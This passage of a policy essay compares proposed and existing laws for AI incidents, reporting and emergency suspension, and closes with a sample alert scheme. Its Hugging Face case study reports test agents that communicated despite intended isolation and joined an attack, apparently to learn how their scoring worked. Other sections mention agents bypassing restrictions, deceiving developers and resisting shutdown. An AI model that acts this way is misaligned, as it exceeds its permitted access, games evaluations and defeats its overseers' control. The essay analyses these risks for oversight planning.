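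The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In California, the theft of a model or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a June draft of the federal bill dropped the requirement of actual harm but also left out models that deceive their developers. The July version covers escapes that cause no harm, and it covers deception if the deception shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

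Regulators can learn from *near misses*, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if they do so within ten days. AI companies might report escapes more readily if prompt reports gave them similar protection from fines, though this protection should not cover claims by anyone they had harmed. Other developers would also need to hear quickly about the fault behind an escape. The July bill's annual summary to Congress, starting in 2028, would be too slow.

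Some companies will miss an incident or prefer not to report it. The July bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, but it does not protect employees who do so, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. This is a serious omission, because people outside a company may be unable to see an escape that stays within its network. Embedded evaluators would also help, because they could see such an escape from inside the company.

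Officials also need warning signs that appear before an incident. The July bill would require large developers to write quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. Useful measures might include how much AI research proceeds without human review, how often agents bypass restrictions, and how often monitoring systems miss these bypasses in planned tests. Each measure should have a planned response. For example, if agents bypassed restrictions twice as often as in the previous quarter, evaluators could repeat their tests before the company gave the agents more access.

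The July bill does too little about risks that warrant a warning but are not yet emergencies. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

### Keeping essential services running

RAND's 2024 assessment listed response and recovery for AI as "not applicable". In later work on resilience, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a partial answer by proposing preparation for the loss of a service, whatever its cause. British planners could start with the water-company scenario in the 2026 risk register. "Not applicable" is still reasonable for the most extreme cases, in which an AI system keeps finding new targets.

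Stopping a model can also cause disruption. If a hospital uses one to schedule operations and order medicines, and the government suspends it overnight, the hospital needs a slower method that its staff have practised. Governments could require essential services to show that they can run for two weeks without their main AI supplier. In Tam's *United States*, an overview for businesses, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie advises companies to restrict what AI systems may do and to prepare ways to disable their autonomous functions.

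Rehearsals would expose problems that are easy to miss in a written plan. Officials could find out whether anyone at the developer answers the phone at night, whether cloud companies can locate every running copy of a model, and how long hospitals take to stop relying on it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut down" their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). That duty seems hard to argue against, since it leaves open who may use the switch.

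Britain has promised better preparation for incidents involving autonomous AI, but its October 2026 announcement included no new powers. In an emergency, ministers might have to rely on the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage and existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. Nobody has tested whether ministers could use them against a model that a foreign company runs on computers abroad.

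### Three ways to suspend a model

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls rather than a law designed for that purpose. The models returned on 1 July. Ten days before the withdrawal, Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary government access to new models. Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) says the order gave officials access 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, and expressly rejected compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that steps like these amount to a licensing system in practice.

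The department could impose export controls quickly because it already has the power to do so, and Congress has exempted most decisions about them from the usual court review. But Congress designed these controls to keep technology from foreign adversaries. They contain no casualty threshold, and they might not stop a company from running a dangerous model on its own computers.

The July FRONTIER bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after a preliminary decision that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could act without advance notice if there was no time to give it. This provisional order would last up to 45 days.

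The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and reach a decision. If the company requested the hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decided on day 40, five days would remain to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. People who knowingly defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

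Courts could not review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. If a model earned $50 million a day, a mistaken 45-day suspension would cost $2.25 billion, more than twice the bill's property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk. The Secretary could reduce this cost by restricting only certain users or functions, such as an agent's access to the internet.

Anthropic's AEGIS draft would make a mistake less likely, because the department would have to persuade a federal judge before it could stop anything. Evaluators would have to tell the department about an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to CNA. A court could act quickly, since American judges sometimes grant temporary orders within a day. The greater difficulty is that officials would have to prove their case when they knew least about what was happening.

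| | Export controls, June 2026 | FRONTIER, July text | AEGIS draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the department's request |
| Speed | Very fast | Very fast | Depends on the evidence and the court |
| Protection against error | Little | A hearing within weeks, then a court | A judge's decision first |
| Protection against abuse | Little | Written reasons, notice to Congress and expiry dates | A judge's decision and a ban on other agencies acting |

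Export controls would be the easiest of these powers for a president to abuse. The July bill would prohibit every other federal attempt, including the president's, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still use export controls by citing another reason, such as espionage.

The AI video entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam similarly complains that Amodei's plan devotes much to controlling AI and nothing to controlling the officials who could switch it off. The best answer is probably to let the Secretary act at once but require a judge's approval within days. This would keep most of the FRONTIER bill's speed without making a company wait weeks for an independent decision.

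### Should federal law override the states?

State governments can act when federal officials misjudge or ignore a danger. The July FRONTIER bill would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of law the bill targeted. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock called the bill's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

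Companies want one set of rules. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, said that inconsistent state laws are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument is fair for consumer products but weak for rules that apply only to a handful of very large developers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

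Trahan's new version would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide which laws those are. It will not always be obvious which law protects people better. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours but cover fewer kinds of incident than the federal law.

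California's government has also recommended giving the state power to shut down a model in an emergency. The July bill would probably not have blocked this, because its limits on who may suspend a model apply to federal officials, and shutdowns are not among the subjects it reserves. Letting officials in both Sacramento and Washington stop a model would reduce the risk that nobody acts in time but increase the risk of a mistaken shutdown.

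### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could attack computer systems. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. The break-in caused no deaths and far less than $1 billion in damage.

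The table applies two existing laws and three proposals to the case, as if all had been in force at the time.

| Measure | Would it have applied? | How soon? | Was the severity threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A duty to report only if the agents' deception of OpenAI counted | Within 15 days | Not by the actual harm |
| Export controls | A poor fit for an internal test | Almost at once | There is none |
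| FRONTIER, July text | A duty to report, yes; an emergency order, arguably | 72 hours for the report; the same day for an order | Only if a much larger attack was a real risk |
| AEGIS draft | A duty to report, probably; a court order, doubtful | Once a judge agreed | Only if that larger attack was also imminent |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | Not applicable | The case fails before this question arises |

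The outcome is least certain under *SB 53*. A model deceiving its developer can count as an incident even if no one is hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to produce such deception. OpenAI's test encouraged agents to break into systems, but not to communicate secretly, so California could argue that the exception did not apply. It would still have to show that the deception had materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

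The *FRONTIER* bill would have required OpenAI to report the loss of control. To issue an emergency order, the Secretary would have needed evidence that the agents could go on to do far more damage, such as disabling hospitals or payment systems. An order would have been hard to justify if OpenAI had already stopped the agents and closed the route they used. The *AEGIS* draft would have required the department to prove much the same danger to a judge before anyone stopped the agents.

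Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* two days after the disclosure of the break-in, but the bill might not cover that incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) explains that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test with an unreleased model. Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would not have helped either, because the model had not been released.

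An emergency order could have stopped the attack only if someone had told officials while it was under way. Evaluators inside OpenAI would have had a better chance, because they could have questioned the test's safeguards beforehand or noticed the agents' messages. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan both provide for such evaluators. Liability works more slowly, but it could make companies more careful in the future. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

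### International action

On 30 November, Burnham, the British prime minister, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, which could decide who takes charge in Britain during an emergency.

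Governments would probably find disclosure easiest to agree on, for the same reasons that led them to share news of nuclear accidents. A limit on training would be harder, because each country would want proof that its rivals were keeping to it.

Inspectors would first need a list of large data centres and the chips in them, which they could check against sales records, electricity use and satellite images. They would not have to find every chip, because training a large model on a small number of hidden chips would be slow. With chips as fast as those in the EU example, training a model at California's threshold takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips, but would take nearly eight years on 1,000. But if developers learned to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing power, training on the 1,000 hidden chips would take less than ten months.

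Inspectors would also have to know what the declared chips were doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should save occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could later repeat short stretches of the training to check the developer's account of it. They would need to do this without learning trade secrets. Governments would also have to agree in advance on what happens to a country that refuses access.

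A waiting period like Amodei's would be much harder to verify than a limit on training. Inspectors would have to know whether a company's researchers were using its newest model in their work, and from outside that may look like any other use of the same chips. Inspectors would probably have to be inside the companies, and China and the United States would be reluctant to let each other's inspectors in.

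### A sample alert scheme

The scheme in the table is an illustration, and no government has adopted it. Its main purpose is to give officials steps they can take before they are sure that a catastrophe is imminent.

| Level | Indicators | Who decides | Actions | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | Agents bypass a restriction or leave a test environment without harming anyone | The head of the national testing body | The developer keeps all records; evaluators repeat their tests; other developers receive a warning | 30 days, unless evaluators find a new problem |
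| 2. Restrict | A model enters outside systems without permission; someone steals a leading model; safeguards against weapons assistance fail | The responsible minister, on evaluators' advice | The minister suspends the affected uses, such as internet access or work on the next model; essential services check their backups | 14 days; a judge can extend this to 90 |
| 3. Emergency | A model resists shutdown or spreads copies of itself; an attack could kill more than 50 people or disable an essential service | The minister, with a judge's review within three days | The developer and cloud companies stop the model; emergency plans begin; the government warns other countries | Seven days, then up to 90 if the judge agrees; renewal needs new evidence |

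The July FRONTIER bill would supply much of the system: 72-hour reports, partial suspensions and renewable orders. The evaluators come from the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan, the restriction on building the next model from his waiting period, and the judge from the AEGIS draft. The expiry dates follow the international health rules, and the duty to warn other countries follows the convention on nuclear accidents.

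The break-in at Hugging Face would have reached level 2 as soon as OpenAI reported it, even though nobody had died. Officials could have kept the agents off the internet for two weeks while evaluators found out what had gone wrong, without shutting down OpenAI's other products. Level 1 might occur often, so its actions are undemanding enough for officials to tolerate false alarms.

At level 3, nobody could recall a model that people had already downloaded, so the government would have to concentrate on protecting hospitals, power and water. The scheme also doesn't address a gradual loss of human influence. For that, a government would need to regularly review indicators such as labour's share of national income and set a deadline for ministers to respond.
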